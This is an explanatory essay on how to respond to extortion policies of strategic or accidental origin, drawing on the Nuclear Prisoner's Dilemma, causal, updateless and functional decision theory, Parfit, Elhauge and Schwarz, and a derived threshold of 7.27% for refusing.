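# Responding to extortion policies that may be deliberate or accidental

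## What is the problem, and what counts as extortion?

In game theory and decision theory, extortion means getting something from another party by making harm depend on that party's refusal. An extortion policy is a rule for harming another party unless it concedes, where carrying out the harm also leaves the threatener worse off. The threatener is the party whose decision procedure contains the rule, and the target is the party that has to respond.

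A target's first worry is usually whether the threatener would carry out the threat. Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* shaped the modern study of threats, concentrated on that worry. A different problem arises when the target can read the threatener's decision procedure and see that it contains a rule to respond to refusal with serious harm, but cannot see how the rule originated. The rule has a strategic origin if someone adopted it because of how targets were likely to respond. It has an accidental origin if evolution or training produced it as a by-product, so that it would exist whatever targets did. It is not obvious whether the target should respond differently in the two cases.

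### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to Cooperate or Defect. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the usual ranking of outcomes for each player, from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

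The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third button, Nuke, which ruins both players if either presses it. In May 2025 CronoDAS, a LessWrong user, posted a question about this game, starting from a passage in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined the players as programs that can read each other's source code. A program could profit against a naive opponent by using a rule that amounts to "I press Nuke unless you Cooperate, in which case I Defect". Nobody would have a reason to install such a rule against a rock that always defects. Yudkowsky concluded that a rational agent should be able to accept mutually beneficial trades but unable to give in to threats. CronoDAS asked what happens to this advice if the threatener has resolved to nuke rocks too.

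Another user answered by asking where the rule came from. You look at your counterparty's code and find it there, and two hypotheses fit what you see. The counterparty may have deliberately modified its own decision-making in the hope of extorting more, or the rule may be the genuine result of some odd evolutionary or learning process. The answer also supplied payoffs:

| Target's move | Threatener's move | Target gets | Threatener gets |
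|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 | 15 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 15 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 5 |
| Nuke by either side | any | −100 | −100 |

The numbers measure utility, meaning how much each player values an outcome. To compare uncertain prospects, decision theorists use expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An even chance of 15 or 2, for instance, is worth 8.5. That is less than the 10 from mutual cooperation, so two players could not do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. (With 20 in place of 15, taking turns would be worth 11 each, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best that the pair could manage.)

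Giving in leaves the target 3 worse off than mutual defection and 8 worse off than mutual cooperation. Refusing leaves it more than 100 worse off. The threatener would lose as much from the explosion as the target would, and ends up 115 worse off when it presses Nuke than when the target gives in.

### Acts, policies and three decision theories

An act is a single choice in a single situation. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier LessWrong post that credits the example to Yudkowsky, contains a version of the same game between a Countess and a Baron, with the Baron's policies written out in full. Under the policy labeled "nuclear blackmail", the Baron defects if the Countess cooperates and nukes if she defects or nukes. He wins with this policy without ever using a nuke if the Countess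 knows about it and would rather lose a little than everything.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a good policy can justify a bad act. David Gauthier held that a person should keep acting on a disposition if its past benefits outweigh its future harms. Derek Parfit (2001) replied with a story about an islander who has made himself ignore threats, a disposition that once saved his life. Someone now threatens to kill him unless he hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so if he complies he will soon be free. Parfit granted that it may be rational to keep a promise after it has become a burden, but he saw little sense in dying for a habit of ignoring threats merely because it had been useful before.

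The dispute arises because one can judge a choice from two points in time. Ex post, after the target has found the Nuke rule in its counterparty's code, giving in yields 2 and refusing yields −100. Ex ante, before the target learns which counterparty it will face, one compares whole policies, and a policy may affect which counterparties the target meets as well as the outcome of a single encounter.

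An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected causal effects and treats whatever the act cannot influence as fixed. If the threatener moves second, after seeing what the target has done, cooperating causes the threatener to defect and refusing causes it to press Nuke. A CDT target compares 2 with −100 and gives in. If both programs instead read each other's code and then move simultaneously, the target's move cannot influence the threatener's. Defecting then gets the target 5 instead of 2 if the threatener is about to defect, and makes no difference if the threatener is about to nuke. So a CDT target defects, and a threatener that has worked this out from the code blows them both up. The familiar view that CDT agents give in to extortion therefore assumes that the threatener moves second.

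An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that looks best given its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. It follows that policy whatever it then observes, so it does not choose again if it finds an extortion policy in the counterparty's code.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, often leads to the same behaviour through different reasoning. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Controlling Constant Programs* presented a closely related idea as a programming exercise. The task is to write a function, agent(), that makes another function, world(), return the highest possible payoff, given that world() calls agent() one or more times. If a threatener predicts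 the target by working through the target's procedure, that prediction is one of the calls to agent().

UDT and FDT are both types of logical decision theory (LDT). These theories take into account logical connections between agents as well as causal effects, according to LessWrong's article on *Roko's Basilisk*, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it. Two LDT agents can therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even if nobody enforces the bargain.

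Newcomb's problem shows how LDT differs from CDT without involving a threat. A predictor sets out a box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. The LDT agent takes only the closed box, which is worthwhile if utility is linear in money and the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. An LDT agent has a reason to depart from the causal answer only if the other party's behaviour depends to some extent on its own. If the predictor's behaviour did not vary with the agent's at all, the LDT agent would take both boxes too, just as it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

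Academic philosophers have been slow to adopt FDT. One of them refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published the report, with commentary, as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The referee recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained after an earlier round of review. The referee also thinks the theory is wrong, but treats that as a separate question from why so few academics support it. A target whose reasons for refusing extortion rest only on FDT is therefore relying on a contested theory.

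### Threats and warnings

Many ordinary arrangements have the form "do this or you will regret it", but not all of them are extortion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished warnings from threats by who would be worse off if they were carried out. Suppose someone announces that he will do X unless you do Y. This is a warning if his doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. Parfit also described the "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even at a loss to himself, but never makes one when he expects that making it will leave him worse off.

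The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, drew the line differently. He wanted to explain why courts enforce some agreements that one side obtained by threatening to do something lawful, but not others. He proposed asking whether the threatened action would have occurred if no threat had been possible. If not, the threat is contrived, and if so, the announcement is an uncontrived warning.

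The argument for this test is based on what happens if the speaker is silenced. If someone can't give an uncontrived warning, the harm happens even though both sides would have preferred a deal. If someone can't make a contrived threat, there is no harm and the old terms stand. The would-be threatener is then worse off, but Elhauge argued that preventing such threats benefits both parties when they make the contract, because people who expect threats build them into its price and rely on it less. If the new terms would leave the two sides better off in total, the side that wants them can offer a bonus instead.

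His test depends on what the threatener would have done if unable to threaten. People easily confuse it with tests of the threatener's purpose or the threat's credibility. A government, for example, may have no single purpose, but the test can still be applied to it. Under the American health reform of 2010, states that declined to expand Medicaid stood to lose the federal Medicaid money they already received, a threat he considers contrived. A missing motive for the harm is good evidence that a threat is contrived, but not proof. A contrived threat can also be entirely credible, because making it changes the threatener's situation. The threatener may now have a reputation at stake, tempers may have risen, or money may have gone into preparations that make it harder to back down. Readable source code makes the Nuke rule extremely credible, but that doesn't settle whether the threat is contrived.

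A mortgage lender will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying. Repossession hurts the borrower and normally lets the lender recover money it would otherwise lose, so by Parfit's definition the lender is giving a warning. The warning is uncontrived if the lender would repossess even if it couldn't announce this beforehand. If house prices slump, however, a forced sale might bring in 120 after costs, while a reduced payment plan would bring in 140. Repossession would then be worse for both parties, so the lender would be making a threat. The threat would also be contrived if the lender would repossess only to frighten its other borrowers into paying.

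One landlord has a better-paying tenant waiting and tells the present tenant to match the offer or leave. Another has nobody waiting and would have renewed the lease on the old terms, but says the flat will stand empty unless the rent goes up. A third can choose between two equally good tenants and would have kept the present one out of inertia, but now sees a chance to ask for more.

| Case | Cost to the one who does the harm (Parfit) | Harm in a world without threats (Elhauge) |
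|---|---|---|
| Lender who recovers more by repossessing | none: warning | yes: uncontrived |
| Landlord with a better-paying tenant waiting | none: warning | yes: uncontrived |
| Landlord who would leave the flat empty | lost rent: threat | no: contrived |
| Landlord with two equally good tenants | none: warning | no: contrived |
| Program with a Nuke rule of strategic origin | −100: threat | no: contrived |
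| Program with a Nuke rule of accidental origin | −100: threat | yes: uncontrived |

For programs, a world without threats is one in which nobody can read the code or otherwise learn the rule. A program that modifies itself to win concessions would have no reason to install the Nuke rule there. A program that acquired the rule by a quirk of evolution would still nuke everyone who failed to cooperate, without warning and with great harm to itself. So the two definitions agree about the strategic program but disagree about the accidental one. Under one definition the accidental program is making a threat, because the harm is ruinous for both sides, and under the other it is giving an uncontrived warning, because the harm was coming anyway. The definition of an extortion policy at the start follows Parfit in looking at the harm to both sides, so it covers both programs. The difference between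 strategic and accidental origin is close to the distinction Elhauge wanted to draw.

### Extortion that nobody announces

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, pointed out that extortion doesn't need a stated threat. In what he called implicit extortion, one party makes things a little worse for its target whenever the target withholds something, and a little better whenever the target hands it over, until the target learns to comply. For example, a supplier might want a shop to buy a useless service for 3 a month. In each month without a purchase, the supplier delays a delivery, which costs the shop 8 and the supplier 1. A shopkeeper who only watches the accounts will notice that the shop does 5 better in months with the service, and will keep buying it. If the shopkeeper takes four months to learn this, the supplier loses 4 on the delays and earns it back within two months of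 sales. The supplier has no further delays to pay for while the shop keeps buying.

A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded before is exposed to this kind of pressure, because nobody presents it with a threat it could refuse. Its records would look the same if the service really did speed up deliveries, or if the delays happened by chance to fall in the months without a purchase. From past rewards and penalties alone, the learner cannot tell whether someone is maintaining a pattern to get a response from it. People similarly learn to carry umbrellas by getting wet, but owning umbrellas does not make it rain more often, whereas deliveries do run late because shopkeepers respond to delays by paying.

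An extortioner can also harm the target by rewarding someone else. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extortioner who demands a fee from one player and threatens otherwise to pay that player's opponent for making a particular move. The scheme works only if the payment is large enough to change what the opponent does in equilibrium and the fee is smaller than the target's loss from that change. Suppose two market stalls both close on Sundays. Opening would cost the first stall 1, after its extra sales, and would cost the second stall 5. An outsider offers to pay the first stall 2 for every Sunday it opens, unless the second stall pays the outsider 3. The second stall is better off paying. The outsider hasn't threatened to punish anyone, and the first stall would gain if the offer went ahead. But carrying it out would leave both the outsider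 and the target worse off, and the outsider would not have considered the subsidy without a fee to collect, so the offer is a contrived threat and an extortion policy by the definition above. As Ramírez and colleagues note, the outsider must commit in advance, because the outsider has no rational motive to make the payment once the target has refused.

One proposal in LessWrong discussions of such cases is that being known to pay extortionists leaves you worse off, while being known to pay trading partners leaves you better off. This test correctly treats the mortgage as trade, since a borrower who would not mind repossession could not get a loan, and so benefits from being someone the threat works on. Nobody wants a reputation for cooperating with programs that threaten to press Nuke. A related sign of extortion is that the target would prefer no encounter at all to either paying or refusing,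 which is true of the shopkeeper with the late deliveries but not of someone buying a hamburger.

### The choice of baseline

All these tests compare what the threatener does with what would otherwise have happened, and people can disagree about what that is. "Pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger" is an ordinary sale, because the customer would not otherwise have had the hamburger. "Pay me $60 or I'll put a lock on your storage unit" sounds like extortion unless the speaker owns the building and the rent is overdue. If a café makes coffee slightly less carefully for customers who do not tip, whether this is extortion depends on how much care they could count on to begin with.

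Elhauge compared his own baseline with two older ones. The philosopher Robert Nozick combined a prediction of what would have happened with a moral standard, which Elhauge thought muddled the results. Schelling used only a prediction, but made it from the moment before the threat, which is different from predicting what would happen in a world without threats. If every landlord in a town uses threats to extract more from tenants at renewal, a sensible tenant already expects this. The landlord's demand then leaves the tenant no worse off than expected, though still worse off than in a world where threats were impossible.

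Even a world without threats does not fully determine the baseline in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. In the answer to CronoDAS, a strategic threatener that decides against the Nuke rule cooperates with anyone who cooperates back, so the target would have received 10. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a defecting rock, the alternative to giving in is mutual defection, so the target would have received 5. Giving in leaves the target 8 worse off by the first baseline and 3 worse off by the second. With an accidental threatener, it is hard to name any baseline, because removing the Nuke rule from a program that evolved with it leaves a different program, and there is no fact about what the original would otherwise have done.

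Baselines can also be manipulated. Suppose that two parties can produce 20 between them, can divide it as they like, and have agreed to split evenly whatever exceeds the payoffs they would get if talks broke down. With a fallback of 5 each, the surplus is 10 and both end up with 10. Now suppose one of them prepares a more harmful fallback, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and the other party's by 11. The fallback payoffs become 4 and −6, the surplus grows to 22, and the even split gives 15 to the party that made the preparations and 5 to the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on bargaining theory, objects to fallback points of this sort. The opponent chooses its fallback to hurt you, not because it likes that outcome or because it is the best reply to yours. It would not ordinarily do this, but it knows that an even split will follow. A rule that takes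 the fallback as given therefore lets the threat affect the division.

### Why the origin looks irrelevant, and why it may matter

One program may have a Nuke rule that somebody installed for profit, and another may have a Nuke rule left over from evolution, yet their code can be identical. Against either program, the target gets 2 if it cooperates and −100 if it refuses, and nothing it does now will change how the rule came about. It therefore seems that the target should give in without asking about the rule's origin, just as a driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder without first asking whether somebody pushed it. A CDT target that moves first will give in to both programs in this way.

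The case for curiosity rests on what happened before the target looked at the code. The answer to CronoDAS assumed that a strategic threatener can perfectly predict the target's response when deciding whether to modify itself. Under that assumption, if the target would give in, the threatener installs the Nuke rule and the target gets 2. If the target would refuse, the rule is worthless, so the threatener leaves itself unchanged and both cooperate for 10 each. An accidental threatener has the rule regardless, so the target gets 2 by giving in and −100 by refusing. Judged from before the encounter, refusing therefore gains the target 8 against a strategic threatener and loses it 102 against an accidental one, even though the two programs look the same when they arrive. These payoffs can be used to calculate how common accidental threateners must be before refusing stops being worthwhile.

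A threatener is responsive if it, or the process that produced it, would have had a different policy had this target's policy been different. This is the property that matters here, and a strategic origin does not guarantee it. In a follow-up question, CronoDAS raised the case of a threatener that expects to meet almost only CDT agents that give in to extortion, and accepts the risk of nuclear war with the occasional rock or UDT agent. Its threat is contrived in Elhauge's sense, because it would have had no use for the Nuke rule in a world without threats. But it never took this particular UDT agent into account, and would have installed the rule whatever that agent's policy was.

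## Why would anyone refuse a threat that is certain to be carried out?

Suppose the target knows that the Nuke rule has a strategic origin. The threatener read the target's code, worked out how the target would respond to the rule, and only then decided whether to install it. The threatener moves second and will not back down, so refusing now gets the target −100 instead of 2. The case for refusing anyway starts from the fact that the threatener's earlier decision depended on how it expected the target to respond.

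The rule raises the threatener's payoff from 10 to 15 if the target will give in, but lowers it from 10 to −100 if the target will refuse. The threatener therefore leaves its own code unchanged when the target will refuse. Because nobody extorts such a target, it never suffers the consequences of refusing, and its policy is worth 10 to it. A policy of giving in is worth only 2.

A target can have reason to refuse even when it fully believes the threat. If anything, certainty helps the target. A bluffer could threaten a refuser and back down when the threat failed, but a threatener that can't back down loses 110 by extorting a refuser and gains only 5 by extorting someone who gives in. It therefore has good reason to find out first whether the target will refuse.

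The target has to keep refusing even after it learns of the threatener's rule. If it would reconsider at that point, it is in effect a target that gives in, and the threatener can see this by reading the target's code.

A CDT target can understand this argument and still give in, because nothing it does now will remove the rule. It may wish it had been built differently, but it can't change that now.

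### Mechanical Blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the disagreement with a case from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. The target receives a letter saying that the program is running.

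A CDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays. It chooses the act that it would be best to learn it had chosen, and once the letter has arrived, "I paid" is much better news than "I refused". The blackmailer can work this out, so she blackmails both agents. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would gladly have paid for a chance to bind themselves in advance to refuse.

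An FDT agent reasons that the blackmailer has already worked through the decision procedure it is now using. If the procedure outputs "pay", she starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresees this and never starts the program, so the agent refuses. It doesn't believe its choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, you can be confident that the other will too, although neither affects the other.

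Real predictors make mistakes, so Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer's mistake will cost the agent $1,000,000. With an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. The break-even error rate is the demand divided by the harm, or 0.1% in this case.

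An FDT agent has no general rule against giving in to blackmail. It refuses when refusing has the higher expected payoff. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that in one of every hundred encounters, a strategic threatener mistakes a refuser for a target that gives in. Refusing is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, which is still far better than the 2 from giving in.

### Deciding without updating

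Most people find it hard to accept that the target should reason as if the letter might never have come. The original argument for reasoning this way is in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains everything the AI remembers and senses, and it has to choose an output.

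Dai proposed asking what would follow if S returned one output rather than another when given X. The consequences appear in any program that calls S or something logically equivalent to it. Dai treated the physical world as one of these programs. Since the AI doesn't know which program it is part of, it keeps a list of candidates, in the simplest case with a probability for each, and picks the output with the highest expected utility across the list.

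Dai's algorithm never updates in the usual way. A Bayesian who observes X would set the probability of every program that conflicts with X to zero and scale up the rest. Dai's algorithm can ignore a program that never calls it with X only if what happens in that program is also logically independent of the algorithm's output.

Dai applied this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have handed over the $100 after heads. Suppose the AI starts with $100 and the predictor is never wrong. An AI that would pay ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An AI that would refuse keeps $100 either way. Dai's algorithm therefore pays after seeing heads, even though it can no longer gain anything by paying.

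The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma can be written as a program in the same way. The threatener first runs S on the input "my counterparty has a Nuke rule". If S returns "cooperate", the threatener installs the rule and then meets the real target. The target runs S again on the same input and gets a payoff of 2. If S returns anything else, the threatener doesn't install the rule, the second call never happens, and the target gets 10. Finding the rule gives S no reason to ignore the payoff of 10, because what S returns on this input still determines whether the target gets it.

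The name "updateless decision theory" came later. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents, by contrast, are inconsistent over time. They would agree to the coin deal if offered it before the toss, but refuse to pay if the coin came up heads.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has also defended refusal without relying on any theory of logical consequences. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. Behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent that is doing worse than a rock should just copy it.

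In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody has a reason to threaten the rock, so it gets 5 from mutual defection. A clever agent that understands threats and gives in to them gets 2, so its ability to respond to threats leaves it 3 worse off than the rock. An agent that ignores threats but can still recognise an offer of mutual cooperation gets 10, which is 5 more than the rock.

Yudkowsky made an exception for opponents that will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms, and a threatener that is willing to nuke rocks raises a similar difficulty. Timing also matters. The rock does well because the threatener knew it was a rock before deciding what to do. A rock facing a threatener that has already installed the rule gets −100, like any other refuser. A defender of CDT can agree that it would have been better to be a rock all along, but still see no point in becoming one after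 the rule is installed.

### Parfit's island

Parfit discussed much the same problem in 1984, and his discussion partly supports each side. He imagined people who are transparent, meaning that they can't deceive one another, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Among such people, you would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, because everyone would believe your threats. You might demand the largest share of the benefits whenever people work together, or even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everybody, including yourself.

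The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when this will make things worse. The policy argument for refusal is essentially that a threat-fulfiller won't threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, since he would then have to carry out a threat that harms him too.

Parfit considers this question in a story about two people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. He has to leave his slave's life worth living, because otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the threat-fulfiller wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave manages to transparently become a threat-ignorer, so the threats stop and he is free.

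Then, by bad luck, the owner of the bomb briefly forgets that his former slave has changed, and out of habit he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer ignores him, and they both die.

Parfit thought it was irrational to refuse. It had been rational to become a threat-ignorer, since the chance of escaping slavery easily outweighed the small risk of a disaster like this one. But refusing the coconut was disastrous for the person who refused and no better for anyone else. Parfit called him "rationally irrational" because he was acting irrationally on a disposition that it had been rational to acquire.

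Parfit argued against a principle about belief. He assumed that nobody could become a threat-ignorer without first coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. Self-interest would then give people a reason to acquire this belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. But that doesn't make the belief true, just as a hypnotist doesn't make you healthy by convincing you that you are. Gauthier was not persuaded, so Parfit argued the point again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He noted that it would be best merely to appear to be a threat-ignorer, but accepted for the sake of argument Gauthier's claim that people are too easy to see through for this to work. A program is similarly easy to see through if others can read its code.

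The fatal threat was a mistake, because the man with the bomb would have let the coconut go if he had remembered whom he was talking to. The story therefore resembles the case of the blackmailer who misjudges her target 0.09% of the time, and an FDT agent that considered such mistakes rare enough would also refuse and die. Parfit accepts the calculation that favours the policy, including the small risk of a fatal mistake. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the final refusal is rational.

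For most refusers, making an exception for threats made by mistake would mean giving in to every threat. If threateners only mean to extort targets that give in, every threat that reaches a refuser is a mistake. The exception would therefore cover all of them, and a threatener could see this in the target's code. Parfit's islander might have been able to make a narrower exception. Since both men are transparent, he could perhaps see that the other had forgotten, and a policy of ignoring threats except from people who have visibly forgotten would have saved both their lives. That policy would be safe as long as nobody could arrange to forget on purpose.

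### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on FDT, describes a case that makes refusing to pay look as foolish as possible. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal to anyone else. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so someone who would refuse can still be blackmailed.

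Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. In reply to a later comment, he said that how a situation came about generally has no bearing on which choice is right.

Another commenter objected that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer fallible enough. That is correct. By the break-even rule, if ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer would wrongly threaten a refuser less than once in a million times. Schwarz answered that such a blackmailer is possible, and this is enough for his purposes. But no human blackmailer is anywhere near that accurate, and people may feel that one should obviously pay partly because they are assuming an ordinary one without realizing it.

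Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Once both have received the letter, a CDT agent loses $1 and an FDT agent is ruined. FDT agents come out ahead only if one also counts how rarely they receive such letters. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

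In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma with a perfect predictor, Schwarz's test compares 2 with −100, while the average over whole encounters compares 2 with 10. His test counts only targets that have found the rule, which include every target that gives in but only the few refusers the threatener mispredicted. If you judged burglar alarms only by the houses burglars had entered, you would miss most of their benefit, which is deterring break-ins. But someone with a burglar already in the house is no longer deciding whether to buy an alarm, and Schwarz asks what a person in that position should do.

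### Three replies to Schwarz

One reply is that refusing does better on average. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that goes through his criticisms, wrote that a trivial calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail, and complained that people defend their favourite theories by pointing to worlds with a probability of zero. But the case Schwarz describes has a small but real chance of happening, because his blackmailer is fallible. The reply would be a good one if the blackmailer were perfect, since a refuser would then never receive a blackmail letter.

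Another reply is that you can't be sure you are the person being blackmailed. The blackmailer had to predict you, perhaps by running a copy of your reasoning. You might be that copy, in which case refusing would prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

A program would have less reason to be so sure that it is the real target, but moderate doubt would not make a CDT target refuse. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the real target, and cares about the real target's payoff either way. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and giving in is worth 2. It would have to be nearly certain that it was the copy for refusing to be the better choice. A target that already knew it was a committed refuser could be nearly certain, since an accurate threatener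 would almost never confront it with the rule in reality.

Schwarz offered an alternative way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A proud or vengeful agent that would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, so blackmailers leave it alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have made people this way. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the target would have to value defiance at more than 102 to prefer an explosion to giving in.

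One commenter objected that changing the agent's desires mixes up goals and strategies. If you can fix any failure of a decision theory that way, you can't tell a good theory from a bad one. The vengeful agent also behaves exactly like the FDT agent, and in terms of the original payoffs it gets 10 when the threatener predicts it correctly and −100 when the threatener makes a mistake. Schwarz is therefore willing to build a machine that would refuse to pay the $1, but he wouldn't call its refusal rational if it cared only about money.

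### Where the two sides part

All these writers can agree that an accurate, self-interested threatener leaves known refusers alone, so a refuser can expect to do better before it meets anyone. They disagree about what a target should hold fixed when it compares its options. Schwarz holds the threat fixed because the target's choice cannot affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this premise. The threatener's prediction and the target's choice come from the same procedure, so in their view the choice cannot change while the prediction stays the same and remains accurate.

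Schwarz, like Parfit before him, rejects the inference that an act is rational because it follows from a good policy. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need that inference in its most general form. Suppose someone pays you $50 to take a pill that will make you want to give away your lunch tomorrow. It might be rational to take the pill. But the money depended only on your swallowing it, and nobody predicted what you would do with your lunch, so an FDT agent sees no reason to give the lunch away. The agent refuses blackmail because the blackmailer's decision depended on what the agent would do. Parfit's argument about false but useful beliefs therefore does not count against FDT, although his judgement about the coconut still conflicts with it.

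FDT also has a technical problem. To consider paying, a committed refuser has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than what it does. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition of this kind, and that nobody has a good model of how to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't have a general method for working out what depends on a function's output. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill raises a related worry about which processes count as predictions of the agent.

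This problem does not affect how policies compare before the encounter. You only need to run both programs to see that a threatener will leave one alone and extort the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any theory loses if someone sets out to punish its followers, so they compare theories on fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals. They count Mechanical Blackmail as fair because the blackmailer cares only whether the target will pay, not how it reaches its decision. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist will read "depends" differently. On that reading, the outcome also depends on whether the program is running, which the target can't control by the time it chooses. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

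People who agree on the payoffs, the threatener's accuracy and the average results of each policy could still disagree about whether "rational" should describe the policy or the act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes to take this question out of decision theory. On this view, a person who refuses is doing something like cooperating with their past self, and the practical recommendations stay the same.

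If no threatener has read a target's code yet, CDT and FDT both recommend designing it to refuse threats, because a policy of refusal will deter strategic threateners. The theories disagree if a threatener copied the code last week. A CDT agent that rewrites itself today can influence only those who read the new version, so it has no reason to refuse a threat based on the old one. An FDT agent refuses in both cases, because last week's copy contains the same procedure that it is using now.

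## What should the agent do when it cannot tell where the policy came from?

A policy of refusing deters strategic threateners but not accidental ones. So if a target finds the Nuke rule in its counterparty's code and can't tell how it got there, the right response depends on how common each kind of threatener is.

### The 7.27% threshold

The answer CronoDAS got in the LessWrong thread *Game theory of nuclear prisoner's dilemma on nuking rocks* was that such a target should pick the policy that does best on average under its prior. Let x be the share of counterparties that are accidental threateners. The rest are strategic threateners that predict the target perfectly, as before, and hide their involvement if they install the rule.

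The commenter compared two policies, which differ only in how the target responds to the rule:

| Target's policy | Against a strategic counterparty (share 1 − x) | Against an accidental threatener (share x) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10, because it never installs the rule | −100 | 10(1 − x) − 100x |
| Give in | 2, because it installs the rule | 2 | 2 |

(The commenter's refuser presses Nuke itself. Defecting comes to the same thing, since the threatener then presses it.)

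Refusing is better when 10(1 − x) − 100x is greater than 2, where x is the share of counterparties who are accidental threateners. The left-hand side simplifies to 10 − 110x, so x must be below 4/55, or about 7.27%. Each percentage point of accidental threateners lowers the value of refusing by 1.1. Refusing is worth 8.9 if they make up 1% of counterparties, 4.5 at 5%, and −1 at 10%.

The commenter thought that 7.27% would be a remarkably high frequency for extortionists that arise naturally, and so favoured refusing. That was a hunch, and how much weight it can bear depends on the payoffs. Write R for the target's payoff from mutual cooperation, S for its payoff from surrender and N for its payoff if the threatener carries out the harm. Refusing is better when Nx + R(1 − x) > S, which rearranges to

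x < (R − S) / (R − N).

The numerator is what the target loses by giving in, and the denominator is what it loses if the threatener carries out the harm. The break-even error rate in Mechanical Blackmail is the same fraction, $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. It makes no difference to a refuser whether the threatener wrongly expected it to pay or had no expectation at all.

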